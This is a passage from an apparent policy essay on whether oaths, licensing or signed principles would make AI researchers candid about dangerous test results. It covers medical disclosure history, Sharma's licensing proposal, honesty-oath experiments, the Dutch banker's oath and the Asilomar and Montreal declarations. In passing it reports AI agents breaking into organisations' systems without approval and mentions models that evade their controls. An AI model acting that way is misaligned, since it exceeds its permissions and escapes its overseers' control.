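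If a legislator questioned the researcher who had seen alarming test results, Laplante's oath would favour silence, since it has a secrecy clause with no exception for danger. Etzioni's and Weaver's would give the researcher little help either way. Engineers who take Suskind's oath promise to prefer "transparency" to short-term gain, but the only thing they specifically promise to disclose is their data. They also promise to ask, before deployment, who bears the risks, but not to tell those people the answer. Her ban on deceptive systems applies to what engineers build, so an engineer could comply with it and still mislead a legislator.

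The Oxford draft, which OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* gives in full, would clearly forbid a researcher to tell the legislator that the tests had found nothing, because that would be describing the work dishonestly. But it doesn't oblige the researcher to describe the work at all, and another clause requires only "appropriate truthfulness" in the work itself. The open letter is softer still. Its signers say that when conscience and professional demands conflict, they will "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience", and they acknowledge that people vary widely in their power to speak out. Drake has a good reason for the soft wording, since most people who work in AI are not in charge of anything and he wants an oath they can live by. But it also means that a signer who says nothing can always describe the silence as wisdom.

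Another part of the Oxford text may create a stronger duty of candor. People who take the oath promise to make their work "governable and an enabler of proper human judgement". Riedener and Schwind argue that a promise covers whatever its purpose requires. If so, this one plausibly covers disclosure to regulators, who can't govern a risk they don't know about. This is an interpretation, however, and a company's lawyer would dispute it.

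Only Gams explicitly requires people to volunteer information. He explains under the fourth promise that researchers who "remain silent" about known scientific facts neglect their professional responsibilities, and that only truly severe circumstances allow them to delay. He gives the example of an economist who finds that selling a national bank would hurt the country, and writes that the oath "clearly demands promotion of relevant revelations". By the same standard, the AI researcher should have gone to the legislator without waiting for her call.

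Gams allows exceptions for national security and intellectual property when secrecy serves the greater good. A frontier AI company could claim both exceptions for nearly any dangerous test result. But he asks for a clear justification each time, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants secrecy, and none of the other drafts includes this condition.

A more serious problem is that his oath also requires swearers to work to remove from science anyone who doesn't follow it. His examples of truths that scientists must defend range from the shape of the Earth to contested claims about sex and gender. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so if the field adopted this oath, the majority could treat the minority as deniers of established fact, and researchers might become more afraid to speak. It would be safer to oblige researchers to report what they have found and leave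 them free to disagree about what it means.

### Candor came late to medicine

The medical oath lacks some of the duties we now expect of doctors, although people who draft AI oaths tend to assume it contains them. Even the phrase "first, do no harm" is missing from the ancient text, as D'Agostino notes, although the sentiment is there. Doctors who swore the original promised to keep secret what they learned about their patients, but they did not promise to tell the patients anything. Doctors who swear Lasagna's 1964 version promise to respect privacy, but apart from a line about admitting ignorance, they make no commitment to disclose either.

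For most of the history of medicine, doctors thought it kind to withhold bad news. The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, from 1847, warned physicians against gloomy prognoses. They were to tell the patient's friends of real danger, and the patient only if absolutely necessary. As late as 1961, the psychiatrist Donald Oken found that about 90 per cent of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues asked doctors similar questions in 1979, 97 per cent preferred to tell the patient.

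American courts did much to shape the duty behind this change. In 1957, a California court used the phrase "informed consent" in the case of Salgo, who was left paralysed after a diagnostic procedure. In Canterbury v. Spence (1972), a federal appeals court held that doctors had to volunteer the risks a reasonable patient would want to know about before deciding, even if the patient did not ask. The American Medical Association added honesty towards patients to its basic principles in 1980.

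Medicine had an oath for more than two thousand years before its members accepted a general duty to tell patients the truth. This history does little to support the idea that an oath for AI researchers would lead to candor about catastrophic risk. It seems to show that people who want candor must ask for it explicitly, and that somebody outside the profession may have to insist on it.

Siafakas writes that most Western medical schools still use the Hippocratic Oath, while D'Agostino and Weaver report that most do not require it. They can both be right, depending on what counts as the Hippocratic Oath. In 1989 Dickstein, Erlen and Erlen surveyed 126 American medical schools. Only three used the original text, while 67 used a modified version and 33 used the Declaration of Geneva, a pledge that the World Medical Association wrote after the Second World War. Two said that they had no oath at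 all. This variety makes it easier to imagine an AI oath that changes as the technology does, but it casts doubt on the single universal oath that Siafakas told D'Agostino he wanted.

### Objections to an AI oath

The most common objection, which Mittelstadt raised, is that AI has no equivalent of a patient. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist who supports digital oaths, told D'Agostino that AI researchers "may never meet those most impacted by their work". Daniel Roy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, called the comparison with medicine "too impoverished" to guide AI research. One can reply that doctors also have duties to people they never meet, for example when they report an infectious disease. Doctors who take Lasagna's oath acknowledge "special obligations to all my fellow human beings", and Etzioni kept that line in his version for AI practitioners.

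The auditor may be a better model than the doctor. A company pays an auditor to examine its accounts, but investors rely on the report, and the auditor must not sign off on false figures to please the client. An AI researcher who tests a model for its own developer is in much the same position. However, an auditor's duty comes from laws and professional rules, not from an oath.

An oath is also hard to apply to large teams. Hundreds of people from many disciplines may contribute to one model, and someone who prepared a small part of the training data can hardly swear that the result will benefit humanity. Surgeons and nurses work in teams too, but usually everyone in the operating theatre can see the patient, whereas the person who cleans the data at a large company may never see the results of the safety tests. A duty of candor would suit such teams better than a duty to prevent harm, because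 each person could still report truthfully on the part they know.

The proposed oaths also lack any penalty. Siafakas suggests telling scientists that they could lose "the right to work in AI" if they broke the oath, but no such right exists. He acknowledges that personal responsibility isn't enough, and he would eventually like regulatory bodies, a treaty and a world court. Weaver suggests a simpler approach in which employers put the oath in their staff handbooks, whose terms typically become conditions of employment, so that it would legally bind employees. This would make the employer the promisee. A company that wanted its researchers to keep quiet about a danger would be unlikely to enforce an oath that required them to speak, and it might be able to waive the oath altogether. An outside body would be a better enforcer, and the Netherlands' compulsory banker's oath shows that a country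 can back an oath with disciplinary measures.

Requiring people to take an oath can cause problems. In 1970 the physicist Charles Schwartz required students in one of his Berkeley classes to take an oath, and the university's chancellor formally reprimanded him, according to a historical note from UC Davis. Weaver wants companies, universities and government agencies to require new employees who work with AI to take his oath. People who sign because they need the job reveal less about their convictions than people who sign unprompted, though they may know just as much about the risks.

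Critics also find the wording of such oaths too vague to guide anyone. John Nosta, a health-technology adviser, told D'Agostino that an oath felt like a "feel good" tactic, and that societies had managed fire with legislation and insurance. Supporters can answer that even vague words start useful conversations. Rotblat expected an oath to have at least symbolic value and to make young scientists think about wider issues, and he wanted universities to teach ethics courses before asking students to sign. An oath could still be specific about candor, with a promise such as "I will report dangerous test results to the regulator within a week" rather than "I will honour the dignity of humanity".

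### Sharma's licensed profession

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession like medicine, rather than relying on an oath alone. She thinks harmful AI comes from engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. She points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools for diagnosis and prognosis. Researchers examined 62 of these models and found none fit for clinical use, and hospitals were already using some such tools on patients. Sharma argues that such basic errors would be malpractice in a licensed profession.

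Sharma proposes that anyone who builds commercial AI products should need a licence, after training at an accredited university and passing a test of competence. Researchers in laboratories and contributors to open-source projects would be exempt because, in her view, they are not building systems for public consumption, just as a scientist who studies a new treatment is not practising medicine. Congress would create a federal licensing board that includes both practitioners and members of the public. The board would decide exactly which tasks count as AI engineering, including whether compiling the data or testing the model does, though Sharma is sure that training a model does.

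The board would write technical and ethical standards with professional associations. Sharma finds the existing ones, including the ACM code, thin. She wants something closer to psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which thousands of experts worked on for six years, testing drafts in the field and inviting public comment.

Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a disciplinary tribunal, which could censure or fine the engineer, order more training, restrict the kind of work they do, or suspend or revoke their licence. To decide who is responsible within a large team, Sharma draws on the 1981 collapse of walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The main engineer had approved an unsafe change by word of mouth, and he argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part. The professional conduct committee of the American Society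 of Civil Engineers disagreed and found that whoever puts their seal on the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma suggests that an AI association could adopt the same rule for the person who gives a product final approval.

People injured by an AI product would also be able to sue its engineers for malpractice, even if they had no contract with them. The engineers would have some protection, because courts judge professionals by the customary practice of their field rather than by a jury's idea of what was reasonable. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do, which would give managers a reason not to demand anything reckless.

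All this is meant to make it safer to refuse an order. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients in a day if the patients would suffer. Similarly, if the profession decided that releasing the most capable models as open source was against the public interest, Meta could not make its engineers release them. The licence would belong to the engineer, not the employer, so an engineer who fell out with one company could take it to another.

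Sharma also comes closer to proposing a duty of candor than most of the oath writers do. AI companies dislike sharing information about incidents. She writes that airlines once disliked it too, but their professional associations now encourage people to report safety problems across the industry. The American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new medical knowledge from colleagues for personal gain. By analogy, Sharma thinks AI companies should have to share information about "serious system risks". She also thinks engineers could cite professional standards when they demand the right to talk to people outside the company. The information would go first to other professionals. Once they knew more, the engineers, their associations and regulators could warn the public. This would let the researcher with the alarming test results tell engineers at other companies, though not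 necessarily a legislator.

Sharma returned to the proposal in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into the systems of companies and organisations without their developers' approval. Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, reports that she had mentioned "rogue AI" when discussing the long term and had not expected it so soon. She told him that a profession would let engineers dissent from a superior's order "without having to resign". But she now emphasised the need for places where ordinary engineers could meet, share information and learn from one another. She said professionalisation would grow out of these places and was "not a quick fix, like passing a law that AI engineers need licenses".

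### Would licensing work?

The legal scholar Bryan Choi, whom Sharma discusses, doubts that professional malpractice standards suit AI engineers, because the field is young and has not agreed on what good practice is. Sharma answers that this is why the field should professionalise. Medicine was in a worse state in the mid-nineteenth century, when perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write.

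This is a good reply for ordinary errors, such as a diagnostic tool trained on bad data. It is weaker for catastrophic risk. If every leading company trains dangerous models with inadequate precautions, those precautions become the customary standard of care, and an engineer who follows them has a defence. The written standards would have to demand more than current industry practice, but the engineers who know the most about frontier models work for those companies.

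The research exemption could also leave much of the danger outside the licensing requirement. A company may discover that a model can help someone build a weapon, or that it evades its controls, months before there is a product to sell. If the company classed that work as research, the people doing it might not need a licence. Congress could close the gap by basing the requirement on how capable the model is instead of whether anyone sells it, but many academics would then need licences too.

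Executives are harder to hold to account, because Sharma's plan gives a licensing board no obvious authority over a chief executive who never trains a model. Engineers' licences would not have stopped the managers who overruled the Challenger engineers. Sharma relies on engineers' refusal and companies' fear of lawsuits. But a company can still fire an engineer who refuses, so the refusal has real force only if the company needs a licensed person's approval, as it does for a bridge. Sharma proposes to hold whoever gives final approval responsible, and a legislature could go further by forbidding the release of a powerful model without a licensed engineer's signature. An executive who wanted to sign would then have to qualify and face the same tribunal.

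Sharma takes the risk of regulatory capture seriously. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and some licensing rules look designed to keep competitors out. Cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Medical boards are short of money and staff, and the public often finds professional discipline too slow, secretive and lenient. She would fund the AI board properly, make its proceedings public, give it equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers, and perhaps hand enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. She adds that the Supreme Court exposed licensing boards to antitrust claims in 2015. That ruling concerned state boards, however, and hers would be federal.

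She also argues that licensing individuals would do less to entrench big companies than licensing companies or models, because engineers could leave and use their credentials to attract investors. This seems right for a small firm that makes medical software, but it is doubtful for frontier models, since a licence would not give an engineer the money for a data centre.

Sharma concedes that professionalisation could take years, as she says most regulation does, but AI companies replace their models within months. If the first edition of the standards took as long as the psychiatrists' manual, it would describe systems that nobody used any more. Rules about conduct would age better than technical ones, because a duty to report a dangerous capability does not depend on how the model works. International competition is another obstacle. Sharma told Gosier that she does not expect the United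 States to slow down unless its rivals do, and a licensing law that delayed American engineers would meet the same resistance.

Since Sharma wrote her article, AI has also taken over much of the work she wanted to license, and it now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. An engineer's refusal to write something matters less when a manager can give the task to a model, which has no licence to lose and no professional association to call. Fewer people may do the work, and each may answer for far more code than they could read. Sharma's rule about final approval would work better here than the rest of her scheme, because it applies to the person who approves a system, regardless of who or what wrote it. That person would need enough information to know when to refuse, so other employees would need a duty to tell them what the tests had found.

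## Whether swearing an oath changes what people do

Experimenters can test on a small scale whether oaths change behaviour, a question the history of medicine can't settle. They choose some people at random to swear an oath, give everyone the same chance to profit by lying, and count how many in each group lie.

### Swearing to tell the truth

The largest of these experiments, reported in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), was a tax game with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned a little money online from a sorting task and then reported their earnings. The Red Cross received 35 per cent of the reported amount, and participants could under-report without penalty. A control group of 953 people took no oath. Everyone else made either a plain declaration of honesty or one of 20 variations, which the researchers had chosen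 from 98 suggestions.

People who took no oath declared 82.3 per cent of their income on average, against 86.2 per cent for people who took one. Ten of the 21 oaths made a statistically significant difference, raising the figure by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. These are some of the wordings, with the share of people who cheated at all:

| What the oath said | Share who under-reported | Significantly better than no oath? |
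|---|---|---|
| No oath | 31.3% | |
| Plain promise of "honest information in this study" | 27.5% | No |
| Promise of honesty "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 18.5% | Yes |
| "misreporting is forbidden in this study" | 21.5% | Yes |
| Dishonest reports mean less money for the Red Cross | 22.2% | Yes |
| "it is my responsibility to report honestly" | 24.4% | Yes |
| "I am an honest person" | 27.8% | No |
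| "I hereby swear upon my honor" | 28.1% | No |
| "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 28.8% | No |

The two best oaths told people exactly what honesty required in this task. Solemn language added nothing, and appeals to trust, compassion or good character had little effect. Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist who did not take part in the research, said in Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior—If the Wording Is Right* that anyone who wants people to keep a promise should make the promise clear. Most of the AI oaths do not make clear what they promise.

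The evidence on wording is weaker than it looks in the table. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 20 variations did significantly better than the plain declaration. They also had no group that read the same sentences without promising anything, so part of the effect may come from the reminder rather than the promise.

The temptation was also small. Three quarters of the players were completely honest, and the 5,398 who cheated kept about 14 pence on average.

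People who swore just before reporting their income declared slightly more of it (87.4 per cent) than people who swore before the sorting task (85.0 per cent). Such a timing effect could matter for a researcher who takes an oath at graduation and might not face a hard decision for a decade. But small effects of this kind call for caution. Many Co-Authors' *Living #24* notes that Kristal and colleagues (2020) found no significant difference between signing an honesty statement before and after giving the information.

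Older work on honesty oaths is also mixed. Zickfeld and colleagues cite an analysis of 124 earlier results that found a small average benefit and signs that journals had favoured positive findings. Field trials on tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud found mixed effects or none, and failed replications and fraud have undermined some of the laboratory research.

### Who knows about the oath

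Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023), in *Why do oaths work?*, studied what makes people keep an oath when nobody will punish them for breaking it. Their experiment had 607 participants. An adviser looked at three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and told an investor how many stars there were. The investor, who couldn't see the cards, then decided whether to invest. The investment paid off if a card picked at random from the three had a star. The adviser earned money whenever the investor invested, whether or not the investment paid off.

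Without an oath, about 10 per cent of advisers told the truth every time. When advisers had to swear to be truthful and the investors knew it, about 75 per cent did. When advisers swore but knew that the investors were unaware of the oath, about 40 per cent did. The oath therefore had some effect even when investors didn't know about it, perhaps because advisers cared about their own integrity or about what the experimenters would think. But more than half of the improvement depended on the investors knowing.

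For AI researchers, this favours a public register of people who have sworn over a small ceremony that no legislator has ever heard of.

The experiment also distinguished lies that the investor might detect from lies that the adviser could always deny. An adviser who claimed three stars risked exposure if a blank card came up, whereas one who claimed two stars could blame bad luck. The public oath reduced the share of advisers who told deniable lies from 87 to 23 per cent. This is encouraging, because a researcher who plays down a risk can nearly always deny having lied. But the advisers knew exactly how many stars they had, and nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

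The investors paid less attention to the oath than the advisers did, and judged the advisers by their record. When Kingsuwankul and colleagues matched investors with mostly dishonest advisers, telling the investors about the oath did not make them keep investing. Investors who dealt with honest advisers came to trust them without ever hearing of an oath.

### Loyalty to colleagues

A researcher who reveals a danger may stop the whole team's launch, so experiments in which lying helps somebody else are more relevant than the tax game. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues ran seven studies with 7,566 people in Britain, Mexico and the United States (*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, 2023). Participants privately rolled a die or picked a shape, and could earn more by misreporting the result. An oath reduced the odds of a profitable report by about a fifth. Other participants took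 the same oath but had a partner, who in most of the studies shared the winnings. Their reports did not differ significantly from those of people with neither an oath nor a partner.

*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* describes a similar pattern. A truth-telling oath reduced the share of dishonest messages from 56 to 41 per cent, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The oath more than halved selfish lies, told at the other player's expense, but had much less effect on lies that benefited both players. A researcher who keeps quiet for the sake of colleagues might not feel selfish, even though the people outside the company who bear the risk gain nothing from the silence.

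### Reading a code without swearing to it

AI researchers already have a code that asks them to report risks, the ACM Code of Ethics, so it would be useful to know whether reading it makes them more likely to do so. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Mittelstadt cited this study as evidence that the code has little effect.

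The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 dilemmas about matters such as users' data, honesty to a customer and the responsibility to report a problem. Most of the dilemmas came from online forums and news stories. The code made no significant difference to the answers to any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

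The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. In the dilemma about reporting, 71 per cent of the professionals who had seen the code gave the more popular answer, against 59 per cent of the others. With about 50 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance. The comparison group had also heard about ethical standards, and nobody in either group promised anything. The design came from an earlier study of business students, which also found no effect. However, McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in other fields where people with a code made fewer unethical choices.

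Knowing about a news story seemed to affect students' answers more than the code of ethics did. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions only during official tests. Nineteen of the students recognised the similarity, and none of them said they would write such software. Students who didn't mention the scandal were significantly more willing to write it. Knowing about the scandal may have made students more careful, or those who follow such news may have been more careful to begin with.

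### The Dutch banker's oath

Bankers have more at stake than students and online volunteers, and Dutch law requires them to swear an oath. After the financial crisis of 2008, an advisory committee recommended that bank managers sign an ethical statement. In 2012 the finance minister proposed an oath for everyone who worked at a bank. *Swearing to be a Good Banker* (Loonen and Rutgers, 2016) reports that the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, was very critical, and that the minister then limited the oath to board members and other policy makers. That oath took effect in January 2013. The council advised against extending it, but the government extended it to all bank employees, including receptionists, from January 2015. The finance minister Jeroen Dijsselbloem told the *New York Times* "we don't know" when asked whether the oath would restore confidence in the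 banks.

Loonen and Rutgers write that the requirement covered 250,000 people in the financial sector. Bank employees, who number about 87,000, swear or promise to balance the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society, and to make the customer's interests central. They also promise to keep confidential what others entrust to them and to "act openly and accountably". A banker who learned that the bank was hiding something from its customers could find support in the oath for either keeping quiet or speaking up.

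Unlike the AI oaths, the Dutch bankers' oath comes with a code of conduct and an independent disciplinary body, the Foundation for Banking Ethics Enforcement. Dijsselbloem warned that bankers who broke their oath could face disciplinary proceedings and have to look for other work, according to DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016). The foundation ruled in few cases: 3 in 2016, 11 in 2017, 24 in 2018 and 21 in 2019, or roughly one a year for every 5,900 bank employees.

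Dijsselbloem was responding to Dutch researchers who had found that two thirds of the financial staff who swore the oath did not feel bound by it. This gives some reason to doubt that a compulsory oath will awaken people's consciences. Some of the staff may have thought they already behaved well, but the survey provides no evidence that swearing the oath changed them. Starling Insights reports that a 2021 survey by the Dutch central bank also found that firms were not consistently building the oath's principles into daily work.

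Dutch bankers swear their oath for the public's benefit, but when Kingsuwankul and colleagues surveyed 198 people living in the Netherlands, almost half either did not know of the oath or thought it unlikely that one existed. Only about 18 per cent trusted bankers. If bankers keep an oath partly because customers know about it, as the card game suggests, then the Dutch oath has much less effect than it could.

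### Reminding bankers of their oath

In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent 51 trained auditors, posing as customers, to meet one adviser at each of 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Every auditor said they wanted to buy a car for €8,000 and were thinking of borrowing the money, although they had €12,000 in savings that they had no plans for. A Dutch institute's calculator recommended keeping €3,800 in reserve, so the savings would cover the car. A loan would cost the customer more and benefit the bank.

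In a third of the visits, the auditors followed only this script. In another third, the auditor first said they had heard that bank employees take an oath, and asked what it was for. In the rest, the auditor complained that their own bank cared more about profits than clients, and asked how this bank protected its customers' interests.

| What the auditor asked first | Advisers who recommended the loan more strongly than the savings |
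|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| How the bank protects customers' interests | 35.8% |
| What the banker's oath is for | 29.9% |

The question about the oath made a significant difference, but the question about customers' interests did not. Weitzel and Kirchler infer that the oath does more than remind advisers about customers. Their data don't support that inference, because the results for the two questions differed by 4 advisers out of 67.

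All these advisers had already sworn, so the study measures the effect of a reminder. Without unsworn advisers for comparison, it can't show what the oath itself achieved. Nearly half of the advisers in the first group still pushed a loan that the customer didn't need, despite a legal duty to swear that was backed by a disciplinary body.

The reminder may also have worked because a customer who asks about the oath sounds like someone who might file a complaint. Weitzel and Kirchler surveyed 130 financial professionals, of whom 30 per cent thought this was the most likely explanation and 25 per cent chose a sense of moral obligation. In an earlier version of the paper, Weitzel and Kirchler (2021) called the real risk of punishment "practically negligible", but an adviser in the middle of a conversation may not have realised this.

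Much of the improvement came from advisers who stopped favouring either the loan or the savings. Strictly neutral advice rose from 4.5 to 17.9 per cent of visits after the question about the oath, while the average balance between the two recommendations barely changed. An AI researcher reminded of an oath might likewise replace a false assurance with a careful non-answer. That would satisfy the duty not to mislead, but a legislator would learn very little from it.

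Before the results were known, Weitzel and Kirchler asked 122 Dutch experts in regulation and policy to predict them. The experts predicted that a question about the oath would reduce the share of advisers favouring the loan by 26 percentage points, from 63.1 to 36.9 per cent. The actual fall was 16 points. The experts also expected the question about customers' interests to work nearly as well. A sample of 502 ordinary working people predicted more accurately than the experts how advisers behave without a reminder. Weitzel and Kirchler speculate that regulators want to believe both that the industry behaves badly when left alone and that their own measures work. Governments considering an oath for AI researchers might have the same bias.

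### Accountants who had to swear

Better evidence on the oath itself comes from another Dutch profession, accounting. From 2016 the law required people with a professional accounting degree to take an integrity oath, which added no new ethical rules or penalties. *When Executives Pledge Integrity* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2023) compares earnings management before and after the change at firms whose chief executive or chief financial officer had to take the oath and at firms whose executives held other qualifications. Earnings management means making profits look better through aggressive accounting or through business decisions such as putting off maintenance.

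Firms did less of both after their executives swore, mainly where the chief financial officer had taken the oath. *Can Integrity Pledges Improve Financial Reporting?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) explains that chief executives are not usually in charge of financial reporting. The researchers could follow the firms for only three years, so the effect may have faded since.

The accountants differed from other executives in more than the oath. Welch (2022) objected that a wave of accounting reforms was under way and that the profession's reputation was under attack. Executives who thought of themselves as accountants therefore had reason to report their figures more honestly, whether or not they had sworn an oath. If Welch is right, the study still suggests that pressure on a profession can make its members more honest, but the oath explains only part of the improvement.

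Companies have to report their results, and the oath seems to have made these executives' reports more honest. Even on the most favourable reading, it didn't lead them to disclose anything they had been free to keep secret. An AI researcher with a worrying test result may not be required to report it.

### From a small lie to a profitable silence

In nearly all the experiments that found a benefit from oaths, participants had to make a statement. The players in the tax game had to declare some income, and the advisers had to announce some number of stars. The evidence therefore suggests that an oath can help people avoid misleading others, and perhaps answer honestly when asked. Nobody in these studies had to decide whether to volunteer bad news. The closest test was the dilemma about reporting in the ACM study, where reading ACM's code of ethics made no significant difference.

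The temptations differ as well. A player in the tax game who lied gained a few pence, in private, without anyone telling them to. An AI researcher who speaks up may lose a large salary and shares in the company, and a manager may have told them to stay silent. Most people in the tax game would have been honest anyway, and the oath made some of the others honest. It is hard to know whether a promise that stops someone from lying for 14 pence would also persuade someone to risk a career. The Dutch advisers received no commission for selling loans, only softer rewards such as meeting targets, and many of them still needed a reminder.

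Saying nothing about a risk is also much easier to justify than filing a false tax return. A researcher can think that the test was flawed, that a colleague will report the risk, or that the public would overreact. Zickfeld and colleagues argue that the most effective oaths in their game worked because they left people less room for such excuses. An oath for AI researchers with a specific duty to report might do the same, though people could still argue over whether a particular result had to be reported.

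McNamara and colleagues note that some of the Volkswagen engineers protested to management about the cheating software but did not go to the authorities. Their objections were sincere but still left the public in danger. An oath to be honest would not obviously have required them to do more, since they had already been candid with their employer.

Still, a modest effect on individuals could matter when several people know the same secret, because only one of them has to speak. If ten researchers have seen a dangerous result and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. If an oath raised each person's chance to 15 per cent, the combined chance would rise to 80 per cent. But colleagues rarely decide independently, and a manager who can silence one can probably silence several.

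A legislator could also use the auditors' method and ask a researcher what their oath was for before asking what the tests found. The Dutch results suggest that this would make a misleading answer less likely, but the legislator would already need to know which researcher to call.

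## What the Asilomar Principles and the Montreal Declaration ask of their signers

The Asilomar AI Principles and the Montreal Declaration both have public lists of signers, so a legislator looking for a researcher to question could start there. Both texts are declarations of principles, so their signers did not swear an oath. But thousands of people signed them, including leaders of frontier AI companies, and they are more specific than most of the proposed oaths.

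### How the two texts came about

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers, executives and scholars to the Asilomar conference centre in California to find out whether they shared a vision for AI. More than 100 people came, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar Principles were written. The organisers condensed the views in existing reports into a list of principles, which they revised after surveying the people they had invited. At the conference, small groups discussed the list and sometimes wrote several competing versions of one principle. The organisers then polled all the participants on every version. At least 90 per cent of them supported each of the 23 principles in the final text.

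Asilomar's requirement of 90% agreement favoured wording that few people would object to. Slightly more than a tenth of the participants could have blocked a duty to publish alarming test results, and some participants worked for companies that would have had to publish them.

The Université de Montréal consulted the public on the Montreal Declaration. It launched the project in November 2017, and over the next year more than 500 citizens, experts and other interested people took part in some 15 workshops, according to the declaration's website. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the drafting, told Canadian members of parliament that participants discussed near-future scenarios and the ethical problems they raised, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. He said that experts should not do this alone, because AI affects everyone and people will not trust it unless they have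 had a say. He added that companies "must stop wanting to write the ethical principles" themselves.

Industry had some part in drafting the Montreal Declaration. The team of philosophers, lawyers and scientists included Joëlle Pineau, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who also signed the Asilomar principles. The final text, which the Université de Montréal presented on 4 December 2018, has ten principles, including one on prudence, with 62 more specific clauses under them.

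### Who signed

Anyone can sign the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) online, and 5,720 people have, including 1,797 AI or robotics researchers. The institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names as signers Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, also signed. The institute says that research leaders at five AI companies and laboratories endorsed the principles, which is different from the companies endorsing them.

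More than 2,200 individuals have signed the Montreal Declaration, according to Innovating Canada's *How Ethical Frameworks Can Unleash the Full Power of AI*, an article the university sponsored. The 306 organisations that have also signed include the City of Montreal, Quebec's financial regulator, several universities, a political party and the Munich embassy of Užupis, a self-declared republic in Vilnius.

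Frontier AI companies are harder to find among the Montreal Declaration's signatories. None of the 15 signatories highlighted in *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* builds frontier models, and neither does any of the hundred organisations on the first, sixth, tenth and eleventh pages of the declaration's full list. Pineau's work on the text did not commit Facebook to it.

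### Support or commitment?

A researcher who signed the Asilomar Principles could plausibly say that they never promised anything. The website invites visitors to "demonstrate your support" by signing, and people can support a norm without promising to act on it. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, call the principles "a voluntary commitment on the part of its signatories", but they do not explain what the signers committed to do.

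Signers also read the same words differently, so a legislator can learn very little from a signature on the Asilomar list about how dangerous the signer thinks AI is. Principle 19 warns against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, thought people should assume that AI would become as capable as possible, and prepare for it. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle but disliked what it seemed to imply. He thought worrying about superhuman AI distracted people from nearer problems, such as job losses. Both men signed, as did LeCun, who has for years dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival.

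Still, some signers endorsed norms that apply to themselves. Under principle 5, "teams developing AI systems" should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis leads such a team, so the principle applies to him. If he ignored it, critics could fairly accuse him of failing to do what he thinks people in his position should do, though not of breaking a promise. A graduate student who signed would be much less open to this charge because they have no team to direct.

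People who signed the Montreal Declaration came closer to making a commitment. The website thanks organisations for their "commitment to responsible AI development", and Dilhac told the MPs that the text lists principles developers "should commit to respecting". He also said the declaration is not binding, though in context he seems to have meant it is not law.

The Montreal text also has a clearer audience. According to its preamble, the principles "lay the foundation for cultivating social trust" in AI systems. Scanlon's Principle F, which can oblige people to do what they have deliberately assured others they will do, applies more easily to a signature whose declared purpose is to win the public's trust. But most people have never heard of the declaration, and few can have relied on any particular researcher's signature.

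### Which clauses concern candor

Even if a signature is a commitment, it creates a duty of candor only if the text covers telling people about risk. The following clauses come closest to doing so.

| Clause | What it calls for | Who would learn of a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar 3 | "constructive and healthy exchange" with AI researchers | Policymakers |
| Asilomar 4 | "cooperation, trust, and transparency" | Other AI researchers and developers |
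| Asilomar 5 | Cooperation to avoid cutting corners on safety | Other development teams |
| Asilomar 7 | Being able to find out why a system caused harm | Not stated |
| Asilomar 21 | Planning for catastrophic risks and reducing them | Not stated |
| Montreal 5.4 | Reports of errors and "unexpected or undesirable effects" | Authorities, stakeholders and those affected |
| Montreal 8.3 | Strict tests before release, open to outsiders | Authorities and stakeholders |
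| Montreal 8.5 | Sharing of errors and flaws | The public, worldwide |

The Asilomar Principles call for transparency in principle 4, but only "among researchers and developers of AI", so a company could comply by briefing its competitors and telling no one else. Principle 7, on "failure transparency", concerns a system that has already done harm. Investigators can find the cause of a plane crash and make the next flight safer, but after a catastrophe that killed most people, there might be nobody left to investigate.

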